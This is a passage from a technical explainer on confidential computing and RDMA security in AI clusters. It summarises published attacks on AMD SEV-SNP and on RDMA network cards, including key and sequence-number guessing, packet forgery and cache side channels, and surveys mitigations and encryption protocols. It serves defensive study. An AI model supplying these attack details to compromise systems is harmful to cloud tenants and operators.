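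AMD told Schlüter and colleagues that it could mitigate Fabricked. The researchers recommend that the security processor check the routing lock, or set it itself, before turning on SEV-SNP, and then rebuild its map of memory. Readers can check AMD's advisory AMD-SB-3030 for BreakFAST patches. AMD also issued an advisory for Staleus. Schlüter and Shinde say fixing Staleus requires a firmware update that keeps the security processor's view of memory consistent with the caches. XCA's page on Mior, online since September 2026, has a section on AMD's response. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers Mior and Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these virtual machines.

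Patches for the known attacks may not prevent every attack of this kind. Schlüter and Shinde scanned the control fabric of the EPYC 9135 from the hypervisor and found about 8.6 million registers that returned data. Most have no public documentation, and accessing the wrong one can crash the whole server. The fabric has 4,096 blocks of 262,144 registers each. If every access crashed the machine and each restart took five minutes, testing a single block would take 2.5 years. They searched by hand and found four more registers that let the hypervisor redirect the security processor's requests. So far, redirecting these requests has only made the security processor time out, but they think someone who knows the chip better might be able to use this in an attack.

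### Intel and Arm

The researchers haven't shown any of these attacks on Intel's or Arm's confidential virtual machines. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) says the attack doesn't apply to either, because neither bases its protection on a separate processor like AMD's. The researchers leave open whether BreakFAST applies. Intel's chips also contain a privileged coprocessor and internal control networks, but Intel doesn't document how they restrict access.

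Fabricked depends on the security processor failing to check what the motherboard's firmware has done. Intel uses signed code and a check on the main processor to verify the firmware's settings. Google reviewed that design and found no weakness of this kind, but said that missing documentation and source code made it hard to assess. Arm's public documents describe a startup process in which every stage is signed, but the researchers had no commercial Arm processor with the feature to test. Customers therefore have no evidence that Intel and Arm are vulnerable, but the lack of published attacks may partly reflect how little outsiders can examine.

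Ordinary virtual machines are outside the scope of all these attacks, since their owners already trust the hypervisor.

### What a tenant can check

A customer can't rely on the measurement in an attestation report from a vulnerable machine. The signature is genuine because AMD's security processor made it, but the attacker replaced the measurement before the processor signed it. Asking for a new report with a new random number doesn't help, since the processor will sign the false measurement again.

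The firmware version is more useful. An SEV-SNP report lists the versions of the security processor's firmware and the processor's microcode, and the chip derives its signing key from them, so old firmware can't sign a valid report that lists a newer version. Customers should find the fixed versions in AMD's advisories and configure their systems to release no secrets to a machine with an older one. This works only for fixes that AMD includes in those version numbers. The security processor doesn't verify the motherboard's firmware, so a customer can't confirm remotely that the provider has updated it.

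Other changes leave almost no trace. The report doesn't show how the chip is currently routing requests. In BreakFAST, the hypervisor pauses the virtual machine, turns on debugging, copies the data it wants and restores the original policy before resuming the machine. A report requested before or after the attack would show debugging as off. The only sign inside the virtual machine might be a short gap in time, which also occurs in normal operation.

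Customers also can't tell afterwards whether an old report was genuine. If they released encryption keys or model weights to a machine before its provider installed the fixes, the safest course is to replace the keys, though they can't take back the weights.

Attesting the GPU separately doesn't solve this problem, because the hypervisor can still read the GPU's encryption keys from the virtual machine's memory. TDISP on AMD servers would depend on the same security processor and ownership table, although nobody has tried these attacks against it. Customers planning to give an accelerator direct access to private memory should require the same minimum firmware versions before accepting the device.

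## Controlling who may use RDMA to reach memory

A server's RNIC carries out any remote request that passes its checks, and most of these checks compare numbers that an attacker can predict, search for or read from the network.

### One write, check by check

Before any data moves, the two programs set up a connection, following steps listed in slides from NetDev, a Linux networking conference. Each program opens its card, creates a protection domain, registers its memory and creates a queue pair. A protection domain groups queue pairs with the memory they may use, and the card refuses any request that arrives on a queue pair in one domain but asks for memory in another. The programs then exchange their queue pair numbers, starting packet sequence numbers (PSNs), memory addresses and memory keys.

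Suppose our 128 MiB batch leaves the sending server as a single RDMA write. With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, the most RoCE allows, the write takes 32,768 packets. Each packet carries the destination queue pair number and a PSN, and the first also carries the target address, the length and the memory key. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, in *NeVerMore* (2022), describe the order in which the receiving card checks these values. The last two rows of the table apply when the target is GPU memory.

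| Order | Check | What the hardware compares | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checksums | The packet's contents with its checksums | The formula, which is public |
| 2 | Connection | The queue pair number and the sender's address with the card's table of open connections | A 24-bit number and an address that is usually public |
| 3 | Sequence | The PSN with the next one the card expects | One of 16,777,216 values |
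| 4 | Memory key and permissions | The key, address range and type of request with what this queue pair may do | A 32-bit key and a valid address |
| 5 | IOMMU, if it translates and the request passes through it | The RNIC's requester ID and the address with the RNIC's page tables | Nothing more, because the victim's RNIC supplies both |
| 6 | The GPU's memory window | The address with the GPU memory that the driver has exposed | Nothing more |

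The network headers have been removed by the fifth check, so the IOMMU receives the same PCIe write whether the request is forged or genuine. It can still stop the RNIC from accessing memory that is not mapped for it, unless a PCIe switch sends the write directly to the GPU.

The receiving program is no better placed to notice, because the card drops bad requests for the program's memory without notifying the program. Xing, Hsu and colleagues point this out in *Bedrock*, a design for checking RDMA traffic in network switches.

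### How hard the numbers are to guess

The PSN is the shortest search. According to Taranov (2021), in *sRDMA*, a talk on a proposed secure form of RDMA, NVIDIA's ConnectX-5 card can send 200 million packets a second. At that rate it runs through every possible PSN in

2²⁴ / 200,000,000 = 0.084 seconds

Attack tools have been slower. Xing and colleagues cite 10 seconds for an early tool on cards from Mellanox, which is now part of NVIDIA, and 23 seconds on cards from Broadcom. The *NeVerMore* tool took 1.6 seconds on a 25-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx. Many open-source RDMA programs start from a fixed PSN, which shortens the search. The standard connection software chooses a random starting value, but this adds at most the 1.6 seconds that *NeVerMore* took.

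An attacker can find queue pair numbers with almost no searching. Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox (ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx) and two from Broadcom. All of them assigned the numbers in sequence, starting from a low fixed value after each reboot. An attacker who opens a connection on such a card can therefore infer which numbers the card assigned earlier.

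*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that ConnectX-3, ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5 cards also issued memory keys in a predictable sequence, and Xing and colleagues report that Broadcom's cards generate each key by adding a fixed step to the previous one. The attacker also needs a memory address. Operating systems normally randomise where a program's data lies, but Xing and colleagues say this doesn't protect the ranges that programs expose through RDMA.

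An attacker can try every PSN, because the card ignores a packet with the wrong one and the victim's connection continues. But a request with the right PSN and an invalid key or address can break the connection. The attacker then has to wait for a new connection, or test keys on a connection of their own and reconnect after each failure. If keys were fully random and each reconnection took a millisecond, finding one particular key would take about 25 days on average. If keys follow a predictable sequence, a few attempts may be enough.

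Randomness doesn't help against someone who can copy the traffic, because plain RoCE is unencrypted and the usual connection software also exchanges setup details unencrypted.

### ReDMArk

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, turned these separate observations into a systematic study of RDMA security. They considered four kinds of attacker:

- an ordinary user on another machine, who can open RDMA connections but can't forge packets
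- an administrator of another machine, who can forge any packet
- someone who controls part of the network
- malware on a computer that already uses RDMA

They found ten weaknesses, which Taranov lists alongside the study's source code.

| Weakness | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Memory keys contain little randomness | Likely values for a victim's key |
| The key generator starts in the same state after a reboot | The keys of services that start with the machine |
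| All protection domains share one key generator | Clues to other users' keys from the attacker's own |
| Memory regions lie one after another | The address of a neighbouring buffer |
| Queue pair numbers increase by one | The numbers of existing connections |
| Programs use a fixed starting PSN | A shorter search |
| Cards have limited means of detecting attacks | Time to keep trying |
| Packets have no encryption or authentication | Readable data and keys, and packets that are easy to forge |
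| Programs put all their queue pairs in one protection domain | Use of another client's key over the attacker's own connection |
| Implicit on-demand paging can register a program's whole address space | Everything in the program's memory, with one key |

Some of these are faults in the cards or the protocol, and others are programmers' choices. Using a single protection domain is one of the easiest choices to correct.

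Xing and colleagues implemented six attacks. One forged packets in another client's connection, one broke a connection with a malformed packet, and one accessed another client's memory without permission. Two were denial-of-service attacks, one using up the available queue pairs and the other overloading the card. They reported that one or two attacking machines were enough to cut other clients' read throughput to between an eighth and a tenth of its normal level. The sixth attack used RDMA to support other attacks, for example by copying data out of a compromised computer without leaving a record in its software logs.

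Forging packets in a victim's connection mainly lets an attacker change data. If the attacker forges a read, the server sends its reply to the queue pair it has on record, which belongs to the victim. To steal data directly, an attacker would instead use a guessed key over their own connection, which works if the server keeps both clients in one protection domain.

*ReDMArk* proposes eight mitigations, by Taranov's count, including ways to randomise connection numbers. Rothenberger and colleagues, who wrote the paper, say operators can deploy these mitigations in existing RDMA networks.

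### NeVerMore

The *ReDMArk* forging tool needed administrator rights because it wrote raw network packets. Taranov and colleagues showed that an attacker can forge packets without those rights, using an ordinary account on a machine at either end of the connection. The attack works only if the attacker and victim share an RNIC that isn't divided into virtual cards.

The attack is possible because an RDMA packet contains the destination queue pair's number but not the source's. The cards in the tests also let any program create a queue pair with any destination, even if another local program was already connected to it. An attacker can therefore set up a queue pair that sends to the victim's partner. The attacker's packets leave from the same card as the victim's, with the same sender address and destination number, so the partner's card can't distinguish them. The attack worked on both RoCE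 and InfiniBand, and against connections belonging to the operating system's kernel.

IPsec, which encrypts traffic between two network addresses, didn't prevent this attack because both users send from the same address, so the card protects the attacker's packets with the same key as the victim's. Taranov and colleagues confirmed this between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards. The older *ReDMArk* tool failed the same test. An attacker on a third machine needs administrator rights to take over the victim's network address, and IPsec does stop the data packets forged this way.

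The researchers tested the consequences on NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use a solid-state drive in another machine. An ordinary user could overwrite any block on the remote drive, bypassing the file system's permissions. The user could also change what a client read without changing the data on the drive. The forged data arrived first and used up the expected PSN, so the client's card discarded the genuine data as a duplicate, and the program received no error.

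One forged packet could in principle do the same to our batch, replacing 4,096 bytes, half of the numbers that represent one token, and the model would continue with false activations. The *NeVerMore* attacks targeted drives and host memory, and the *Bedrock* threat model also concerns the main memory of servers. The attacks should also work against GPU memory, because the RNIC makes the same checks whether an address leads to host memory or to a GPU, but these experiments don't demonstrate it.

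Other attacks in the study interrupt a connection without touching its data. An administrator on another machine forged the notices that tell a card to slow down because the network is congested, which cut a connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes a second to 0.04. Forging a disconnection notice needs no special rights and works from anywhere on the network, even with IPsec on. The kernel protects such notices with secret 32-bit values, but because the generator was weak, an attacker could recover them in under an hour on a machine where they had an account. Programs close the connection because they trust the notice, so Taranov and colleagues suggest that programs first challenge the other side to confirm.

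The researchers told Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group about the flaws before publication. A card maker could use a firmware update to forbid two local connections to the same destination, but this might slow down new connections and reveal which destinations are in use. Adding the source number to every packet would be more robust, but it requires changing the standard and the cards that follow it.

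As recently as 2025, *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* warned that a leaked key can let one cloud customer read or corrupt another's data. The tests of number generators described above covered cards only up to the ConnectX-6 Dx, two generations before the ConnectX-8 cards in the DGX B300, so they don't show whether newer cards still generate predictable numbers. An operator can check this with the test programs that Taranov published for memory keys, addresses and queue pair numbers.

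### Giving each connection less to reach

A server program can give each client its own protection domain. A key from one client's domain then fails on another client's connection, so an attacker who correctly guesses a victim's key can't use it over the attacker's own connection. Searching for keys also becomes harder, because the attacker can no longer test guesses this way.

A memory window has its own key and covers only part of a registered region, which narrows access further. Taranov explains that a "type 2" window can be tied to a single queue pair. Few programs use memory windows or more than one protection domain. Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source RDMA systems had a single protection domain, and Xing and colleagues found no memory windows in the 13 systems they examined.

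Neither method stops the forgery in *NeVerMore*, because the forged packet arrives on the victim's own queue pair, which is in the correct domain and is allowed to use the window. The attacker still needs a valid key to write to registered memory, so random keys are also useful.

Keeping memory registrations brief gives an attacker less time. Linux's storage driver registers each buffer for one operation and cancels the registration afterwards. To corrupt its memory, Taranov and colleagues had to assume that the attacker had seen the latest PSN and key, and that the queue held one operation at a time. SPDK, a popular storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel, registered its memory once, used one key for all of it, and was much easier to attack.

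AI programs resemble SPDK in this respect, because they usually keep GPU buffers registered for the whole job. Pinning GPU memory is slow, so registering buffers again for every batch could more than double the transfer time. A memory window should be faster, because the buffer stays pinned and the program only opens a window before the transfer and cancels the window's key afterwards. Developers should test this with GPU memory before relying on it.

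A provider can also divide one RNIC into several virtual cards, each with its own requester ID and IOMMU page tables. A forged request to one customer's virtual card can then reach only the memory mapped for that customer. Dividing the card this way should also stop the local form of *NeVerMore*, if the host prevents customers from taking each other's network addresses. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* moves the RDMA software onto a DPU, where the provider can enforce separate protection domains and short-lived keys for each customer.

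### Checks in the network switch

*Bedrock* adds the missing checks without changing the RNICs or the RDMA programs. It runs them on switches whose packet processing an operator can program, normally the switch at the top of each rack, and checks traffic in three ways.

The switch knows which port each machine is connected to, and drops any packet whose source address belongs to a machine on a different port. This stops forgery from another machine, but not from another program on the same machine, whose packets arrive through the right port. To stop that, a small monitor in each machine's kernel records which process created each queue pair. When a program sets up a connection, the monitor replaces the destination number with the program's own queue pair number. The switch then looks up the real destination for that number and restores it. Even if an attacker requests the victim's destination,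 its packets go only where its own queue pair may send.

The switch holds a list of memory address ranges and the operations that each group of queue pairs may perform on them. Switches have little space for these rules, so the operator can save some by applying them to whole 4 KB pages. Small objects that share a page then share its permissions, as they do with an IOMMU.

The switch logs each request rather than every packet, so our batch would produce one entry instead of 32,768. It also counts the different keys each machine tries and blocks any machine that tries too many. The logs can reveal data theft that would otherwise leave no trace.

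Xing and colleagues report that data transfers run at native RDMA speed with these checks in place. They priced a suitable 3.2-terabit switch at $8,695, or about $2.70 per gigabit per second of capacity, compared with $13.80 for a programmable network card. That switch has half the combined capacity of the eight cluster cards in one DGX B300. A faster model may be difficult to find because Intel, whose Tofino chips were among the best known for programmable switches, stopped developing new ones in 2023.

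*Bedrock* also assumes the network is trustworthy. The switch has to read and rewrite RDMA headers, which it can't do if the servers encrypt them end to end. One of the two checksums has to be turned off, because current switches can't easily recalculate it. Taranov and colleagues add that *Bedrock* can't recognise forged congestion notices and doesn't detect attacks that stay inside one machine.

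| Remedy | Guessed key on the attacker's own connection | Packets forged in the victim's connection | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys and numbers | Makes it slower | Makes it slower | No help if the attacker can read the traffic |
| Separate protection domains | Stops it | Does not stop it | Programmers have to add them |
| Memory windows tied to one queue pair | Stops it | Does not stop it | Programmers have to add them |
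| Short-lived registrations | Leaves less time | Leaves less time | Registering GPU memory is slow |
| A virtual RNIC for each customer | Stops it between customers, but not between clients of one service | Stops local forgery if customers can't change address | Virtual cards share the physical card's caches |
| *Bedrock* | Stops it where the rules cover the memory | Stops it | Needs programmable switches and readable headers |

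On a cluster with one owner and trusted users, separate protection domains and a closed network may be enough. If strangers share the cards, giving each customer a virtual RNIC matters more, because the provider can impose this without relying on customers' code.

### Leaks and exhaustion on a shared card

Virtual cards still share one physical chip. An RNIC keeps the details of recent connections and memory regions in a small on-chip cache and fetches the rest from main memory over PCIe, which takes longer. *Pythia*, a 2019 attack by Tsai, Payer and Zhang, uses this timing difference as a side channel. The attacker, a client of the same server as the victim, pushes the victim's entry out of the cache, waits, and then times its own read of the same data. A fast read means the victim has used the data in the meantime. The attack took 57 microseconds and was 97% accurate. The researchers tested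 it on four kinds of card and on Crail, a system that stores data in host memory.

A neighbour can also fill the cache, by accident or on purpose. *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation* identifies these caches as one reason cloud providers struggle to keep one customer's RDMA traffic from slowing another's. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) studies the problem in containers (packaged programs that share the host's kernel) because earlier work had concentrated on virtual machines and bare-metal servers.

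*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a 100-gigabit ConnectX-6. The victim sent large messages over four queue pairs at 91.5 gigabits a second. A neighbour then opened 100 queue pairs and sent 512-byte messages on each. The victim's speed fell to 63 gigabits a second and then to 3.3, although the link was carrying only about 38 in total. At that speed, our batch would take 325 milliseconds instead of 12.

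A card accepts far more than one hundred queue pairs. Xing and colleagues give limits of 32,707 for Broadcom's cards and 261,359 for Mellanox's. Reaching the limit causes a different failure, in which nobody can open a new connection. Taranov and colleagues reached it from an ordinary account and stopped even the kernel from opening new connections, because the limit applied to the whole machine rather than to each user.

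Linux's RDMA controller can limit the RDMA resources each container uses, though Taranov and colleagues say few administrators know about it. The limit prevents a local user from taking every connection, but remote clients can use up a smaller allowance more easily, so a service should also authenticate its clients and limit their connections. Wang and colleagues note that the controller sets a single limit for queue pairs, memory regions and several other objects combined. An administrator therefore can't allow a container many memory regions but only a few queue pairs.

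Software that shares out bandwidth doesn't solve the problem either, because it controls queue pairs only after they have been created, when they are already competing for the cache. The victim still lost 87.3% of its throughput with the scheduler Justitia and 88.4% with PeRF.

*MTRDMA* adds a layer to the standard RDMA library inside the container. Before the card creates anything, the layer compares each request with the customer's quota and rejects it if the quota is full. The check takes about 0.13 microseconds, and creating a queue pair takes about 36 microseconds longer in total. Data transfers don't pass through the layer. In the tests, *MTRDMA* reduced the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08% when the neighbour created too many queue pairs, and from 76.3% to 0.1% when it registered too many memory regions.

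The layer runs inside the customer's own program, so a hostile customer can bypass or alter it. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the kernel's coarse limit as a second barrier, and compare the quota records with the kernel's count to detect tampering. They describe the system as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. It doesn't cover virtual machines that control an RNIC directly, and it doesn't prevent side channels such as *Pythia*.

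The quotas must also add up to less than the cache can hold, which is between 50 and 100 queue pairs per port on a ConnectX-6. The system ran with 256 customers at once, but 100 queue pairs would give each of them less than one. That result probably shows that the quota software can handle 256 customers, but not that all of them could use the card at full speed. A provider that rents out each GPU with its own RNIC avoids the problem, because customers then don't share a card's cache.

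## Encrypting and authenticating RDMA traffic

Stopping a packet forged in the victim's own connection requires cryptography, because protection domains and memory windows don't block it. The RNIC has to use it to verify who sent a packet, and whether someone altered it on the way, before accessing memory.

### What a secure protocol adds

Taranov lists four properties that RDMA needs. Authentication establishes who sent a packet, and integrity lets the receiver detect any change to it. Encryption hides the data from everyone except the sender and receiver. Replay protection ensures that the receiver acts on each packet only once.

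RoCE's checksums don't provide integrity, since anyone can calculate them. Taranov warns that if RDMA packets carry program code, an attacker who alters them can run code on the receiving machine. In 2005, Manhee Lee and colleagues proposed replacing a 32-bit checksum in InfiniBand packets with a message authentication code (MAC), the same kind of keyed tag that protects data on its way to a confidential GPU. If only the two ends have the key, the MAC provides authentication and integrity.

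A MAC alone doesn't stop replay. An attacker could record one packet of our 128 MiB batch and resend it after the next batch has arrived in the same buffer. The tag is still correct because the packet is genuine, so the RNIC might overwrite 4,096 bytes of the new batch with old data. The remedy, as on the GPU link, is to have the tag also cover a running count.

The count matters for encryption too. AES-GCM turns the key and a number called a nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, then combines the stream with the data by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The nonce can be public, but the sender must never use it twice with the same key. Otherwise two packets get the same stream, and anyone who combines the encrypted packets cancels it out:

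C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the encrypted packets and P₁ and P₂ the originals. An attacker who can guess one original can read the other. With AES-GCM, a reused nonce can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which lets the attacker forge packets.

### Why the program can't do this alone

A program could encrypt its data and add an authentication tag before giving it to the RNIC, and the program at the other end could check the tag and decrypt. This would keep the data secret and reveal changes to it. But the receiving RNIC writes to memory before the program can check the tag, so a forged write overwrites the buffer before it is detected. If the write went to some other buffer, the program may never check it. Forged reads are even harder to catch, because the RNIC answers them without involving the program.

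RDMA also has two-sided transfers, in which the receiving program prepares a buffer for each incoming message. The card handles these transfers, but Taranov points out that it can't discard a packet on the program's behalf, so a forged message uses up one of the prepared buffers. The processor then has to verify every message, the kind of work RDMA is supposed to avoid.

RDMA bypasses the kernel, so encryption in the operating system doesn't protect its traffic. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) gives the example of a language model that runs on two servers, one processing prompts and the other generating answers. The first server sends its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for each prompt, to the second over RDMA. Neither TLS (the encryption behind secure websites) nor the kernel's own IPsec covers this transfer. An administrator who has turned on IPsec in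 the kernel could easily believe that the cache is encrypted when it isn't.

### sRDMA, field by field

sRDMA, which Taranov and three colleagues published in 2020, moves the cryptography into the network card. The program creates a secure queue pair, gives it a key that both ends share, and chooses a level of protection. The lowest level authenticates only the packet's headers. This takes little work, but an attacker can still change the data. The middle level authenticates the whole packet, and the highest also encrypts the data.

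sRDMA marks protected packets using three of the seven reserved bits in a RoCE packet's transport header, which also contains the queue pair number and PSN. Zero means an ordinary packet, and each of the other seven values means that a secure header follows with a MAC of a particular size. Protected and ordinary connections can therefore share a network. With AES-128, the secure header adds 16 bytes per packet, compared with 32 for IPsec. Over the 32,768 packets of our batch, that is 512 KiB instead of 1 MiB, or 0.4% of the data instead of 0.8%.

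RDMA's 24-bit packet sequence number repeats too quickly to serve as a nonce. In sRDMA, both ends keep a 64-bit count but send only its last 24 bits. At 200 million packets a second, the full count would take about 2,900 years to repeat.

The receiver works out the missing bits from its own count. Suppose the last packet was number 33,554,430 and the next one has a PSN of 1. The packet could be number 1, 16,777,217, 33,554,433 and so on, in steps of 2²⁴. The receiver checks the MAC using 33,554,433 because it is closest to the last packet's number. If an attacker replays packet 16,777,217, its PSN is also 1, but the sender calculated its MAC with the older count, so the check fails.

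**The keys.** A program can install a separate key for each connection, or install one key for a whole protection domain and let the cards derive the rest:

connection key = PRF(domain key, port addresses, queue pair numbers)

A pseudorandom function (PRF) produces output that looks random to anyone without the domain key. Both ends have all the inputs, so they can compute the same connection key without sending it.

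Like a memory window, sRDMA can restrict a client to a chosen range of addresses within a registered memory region. It enforces this limit with a cryptographic check that uses the existing secure header, so packets don't get longer. A client can also pass its access on to another client.

Taranov and his colleagues built a prototype on the Broadcom Stingray PS225, a network card with eight Arm processor cores and encryption hardware. The sending host passes unprotected data to its card, which protects the packets. The receiving card validates each packet before writing it to memory. They report that the prototype reached the network's full speed and added less than 9% to latency. The card's ports run at 25 gigabits a second, so the test doesn't show whether an 800-gigabit RNIC could also run at full speed.

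### Key storage for 100,000 connections

The amount of data a card must store for each connection can limit how many connections it can protect. Taranov gives the figures per connection, and the table shows the totals for 100,000 connections.

| | IPsec | sRDMA | sRDMA with derived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 16 bytes each: 1.6 MB | 16 bytes each: 1.6 MB | 16 bytes in all |
| Counters | 16 bytes each: 1.6 MB | 10 bytes each: 1.0 MB | 10 bytes each: 1.0 MB |
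| Total | 3.2 MB | 2.6 MB | 1.0 MB |

The 10 bytes are probably what it takes to extend two existing 24-bit counters, one for each direction, to 64 bits.

Commercial RNICs typically have only a few megabytes of fast on-chip memory, according to *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source RNIC design. IPsec's 3.2 MB could fill most of that memory and push out other connection details.

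The 1.0 MB total assumes that all the connections belong to one protection domain. If a server gives each of 100,000 clients its own domain, as advised to protect against stolen memory keys, it needs 100,000 domain keys and the total returns to 2.6 MB. One domain for each of 1,000 customers is a reasonable compromise, since the domain keys take up only 16 KB. Derived keys also weaken security, because anyone who steals a domain key can work out the key of every connection in that domain.

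### Protocols for working networks

sRDMA remains a research design, so operators have to choose among other protocols. These differ mainly in who shares a key.

**MACsec** encrypts each Ethernet link separately. The devices at the two ends of a cable share a key, and a switch decrypts every packet, reads it and encrypts it again for the next cable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that every device on the route must therefore be trustworthy. MACsec works below RDMA, so it protects RoCE without changes to the protocol. According to NetDevConf's summary of Inavolu and Hasan's talk, Linux already lets network hardware do the encryption without loading the host's processor.

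Inavolu and Hasan use Marvell's OCTEON DPUs, which they say encrypt RDMA traffic at line rate. However, software on the DPU generates the RDMA packets, and it may be slower than the encryption hardware. Each server also advertises to Kubernetes whether it has both RDMA and MACsec, so a job that requests both can't be placed on a server without encryption.

**IPsec over RoCE** encrypts traffic from one host to another. NVIDIA has offered it since August 2020, starting with the ConnectX-6 Dx, a card for networks of up to 200 gigabits a second. Switches can read the IP addresses, but not the queue pair numbers, memory keys or data. Taranov objects that the operating system sets the rules for each remote IP address, while RDMA programs need them for each queue pair. Two users behind one address share the same protection, which is how *NeVerMore* got past IPsec. IPsec over RoCE also doesn't work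 on native InfiniBand.

*1RMA* (Singhvi et al., 2020), Google's proposal for a new kind of remote memory access, criticises how RDMA network cards (RNICs) handle encryption keys. Programs had to trust lower layers of software with their keys, and the cards didn't support replacing keys during use. That is a serious shortcoming in a cloud, where a customer's program and the provider's software may not trust each other.

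**PSP**, which Google published in 2022, uses derived keys to support very many connections. The receiving card holds a master key. When a connection opens, the card derives a key from the master key and a 32-bit connection number, and the receiving host sends both the derived key and the number to the other host over an already secure channel. Every packet carries the number, so the card can derive the key again instead of storing it.

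According to slides from NetDevConf, PSP is designed to support more than 10 million connections and 100,000 new ones a second, with nearly every new key ready within 100 microseconds. By Taranov's figures, IPsec would need 320 MB for 10 million connections. PSP also leaves enough of each packet readable for switches to monitor individual connections and spread them over several routes. Heer and colleagues report that PSP is coming into production use at NVIDIA and Google. Linux added PSP support in version 6.18, but for TCP connections, so it may not cover RDMA.

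**Ultra Ethernet** replaces RoCE with a new protocol, which a consortium of more than 100 companies released in 2025. Its optional security layer draws on sRDMA, PSP, IPsec and MACsec, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Network cards need to support the protocol, but most existing Ethernet switches can carry it.

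The security layer groups cards into secure domains, each of which can serve one or more jobs. A management service gives all members of a domain the same domain key, which they can use to encrypt directly or to derive a different key for each sender. A third mode derives keys in a way that suits a server with many clients. The default encryption is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a 16-byte tag.

Sharing a key makes nonces harder to manage, because two senders that use the same key must never use the same nonce. Ultra Ethernet builds each nonce from a 48-bit packet count and a 16-bit epoch number. The management service changes the epoch number when members join or leave. Two senders can safely use the same count if each has its own derived key.

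A key can also safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. With 4,096 bytes in each packet, the lower limit is 4,096 of our batches, which an 800-gigabit card sends in about 5.5 seconds. The card would reach the upper limit in about 17 minutes. If the eight cluster cards of a DGX B300 all encrypted with the domain key directly, they would reach the lower limit in 0.7 seconds. To avoid constant key distribution, cards can derive new sender keys automatically as the packet count rises.

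In Ultra Ethernet, a network card opens a temporary context when it has data to send, rather than keeping a permanent connection. An attacker can therefore try to replay an old opening packet. To prevent this, the receiver can either choose a random starting packet sequence number (PSN), which adds a round trip, or store the PSN at which the last context ended. If that context closed at PSN 5,000, the receiver accepts a new one only if it starts at 5,001 or higher, and rejects a replayed opening packet with a lower number. Encrypted contexts must also close after two billion packets, which takes about 82 seconds at 800 gigabits a second.

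Switches in an Ultra Ethernet network don't hold the keys, but they need to report congestion. They can mark packets or, when a queue is full, cut off the data and forward only the headers. The authentication tag doesn't cover these changes, so a malicious switch can slow the traffic, but it can't read encrypted data or alter it unnoticed.

| Protocol | Who holds the keys | What switches can read | Hardware and speed |
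|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two ends of each cable | Everything | DPUs and switches with MACsec; line rate on OCTEON, according to Inavolu and Hasan |
| IPsec over RoCE | The two hosts, through their operating systems | IP addresses, packet sizes and timing | NVIDIA RNICs from the ConnectX-6 Dx, a card of up to 200 gigabits a second |
| PSP | A master key in the receiving card; a connection key at both ends | Outer headers, and any part of the packet that the operator leaves unencrypted | Coming into use at NVIDIA and Google; designed for 10 million connections |
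| Ultra Ethernet security | All members of a domain and the management service | IP addresses, congestion marks, and any headers that the operator leaves unencrypted | New cards that include the optional security layer; designed for links of 400 gigabits a second or more |

Most of the speeds are design targets or card ratings. An operator with 800-gigabit RNICs should measure RDMA throughput with encryption on and off before relying on these figures.

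### New designs from 2026

Heer and colleagues added AES encryption to BALBOA, which runs at 100 gigabits a second on a programmable chip and can write directly to GPU memory. Encryption doesn't reduce throughput, and the 44 nanoseconds of delay it adds are negligible compared with the roughly 10.7 milliseconds our batch would take at that speed.

The design builds each nonce from the queue pair number and a packet counter, both of which the card already tracks. This is safe only if the counter doesn't repeat under the same key. Many cards reuse their queue pair numbers after a reboot, so the system would also need a new key after each restart. The larger weakness is that BALBOA's encryption, AES in counter mode, has no authentication tag. An attacker who flips one bit of an encrypted packet flips the same bit of the decrypted activations. If the attacker also recalculates the packet's checksum,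 it won't reveal the change.

Encrypting in the switch would let an operator keep older RNICs. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, tried this on a programmable Tofino switch, which has no encryption hardware. It encrypts with lookup tables instead, passing each packet through its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes of data. A packet with 128 bytes of data needs 80 passes, and one with 4,096 bytes would need 2,560.

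Throughput peaked at 1.9 gigabits a second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted RDMA writes between the same servers. With 256 bytes in each packet, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 gigabits a second. At the peak rate, our batch would take more than half a second to transfer.

Bångsbo and colleagues' system is not secure enough for production use, although they consider it viable for that purpose. It encrypts identical 16-byte blocks identically, so patterns in the data remain visible, and it doesn't protect against replay or tampering. Data also travels from the server to the switch in plaintext. Because Intel is abandoning Tofino, the researchers suggest reusing their method in other hardware or in the Linux kernel.

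*Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes an extension to IPsec's successor that would bring derived keys to AI clusters that use neither PSP nor Ultra Ethernet. A card could derive each key from a root key and packet details such as the connection, epoch and direction of travel. If several cards send under the same root key, each must add something unique to the key or the nonce.

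The proposal is an early draft for the IETF and doesn't yet specify the derivation function. It also leaves replay protection unresolved. A receiver that stores nothing about a connection can't detect a replayed packet, and RoCE's 24-bit packet sequence number (PSN) repeats too soon to prevent replays. Replay protection would therefore require counters, which would take up some of the memory the proposal saves.

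### What encryption doesn't prevent

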